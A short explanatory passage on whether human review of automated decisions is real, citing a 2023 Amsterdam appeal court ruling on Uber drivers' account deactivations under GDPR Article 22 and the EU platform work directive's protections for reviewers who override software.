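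Courts can find out whether a person really reviewed a decision if they can demand the evidence. In 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam considered the case of Uber drivers who had lost their accounts after software suspected them of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic and applied Article 22 of the GDPR. A union and a campaign group helped the drivers bring the case. Few people who are refused a loan or a benefit will have such help.

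The platform work directive addresses one reason reviewers sign without objecting. It protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing their job, including when they override the program, for example to restore a courier's account. It also requires platforms to give them the training and authority to do so. The directive doesn't set how much time reviewers should have for each case, though national laws could.
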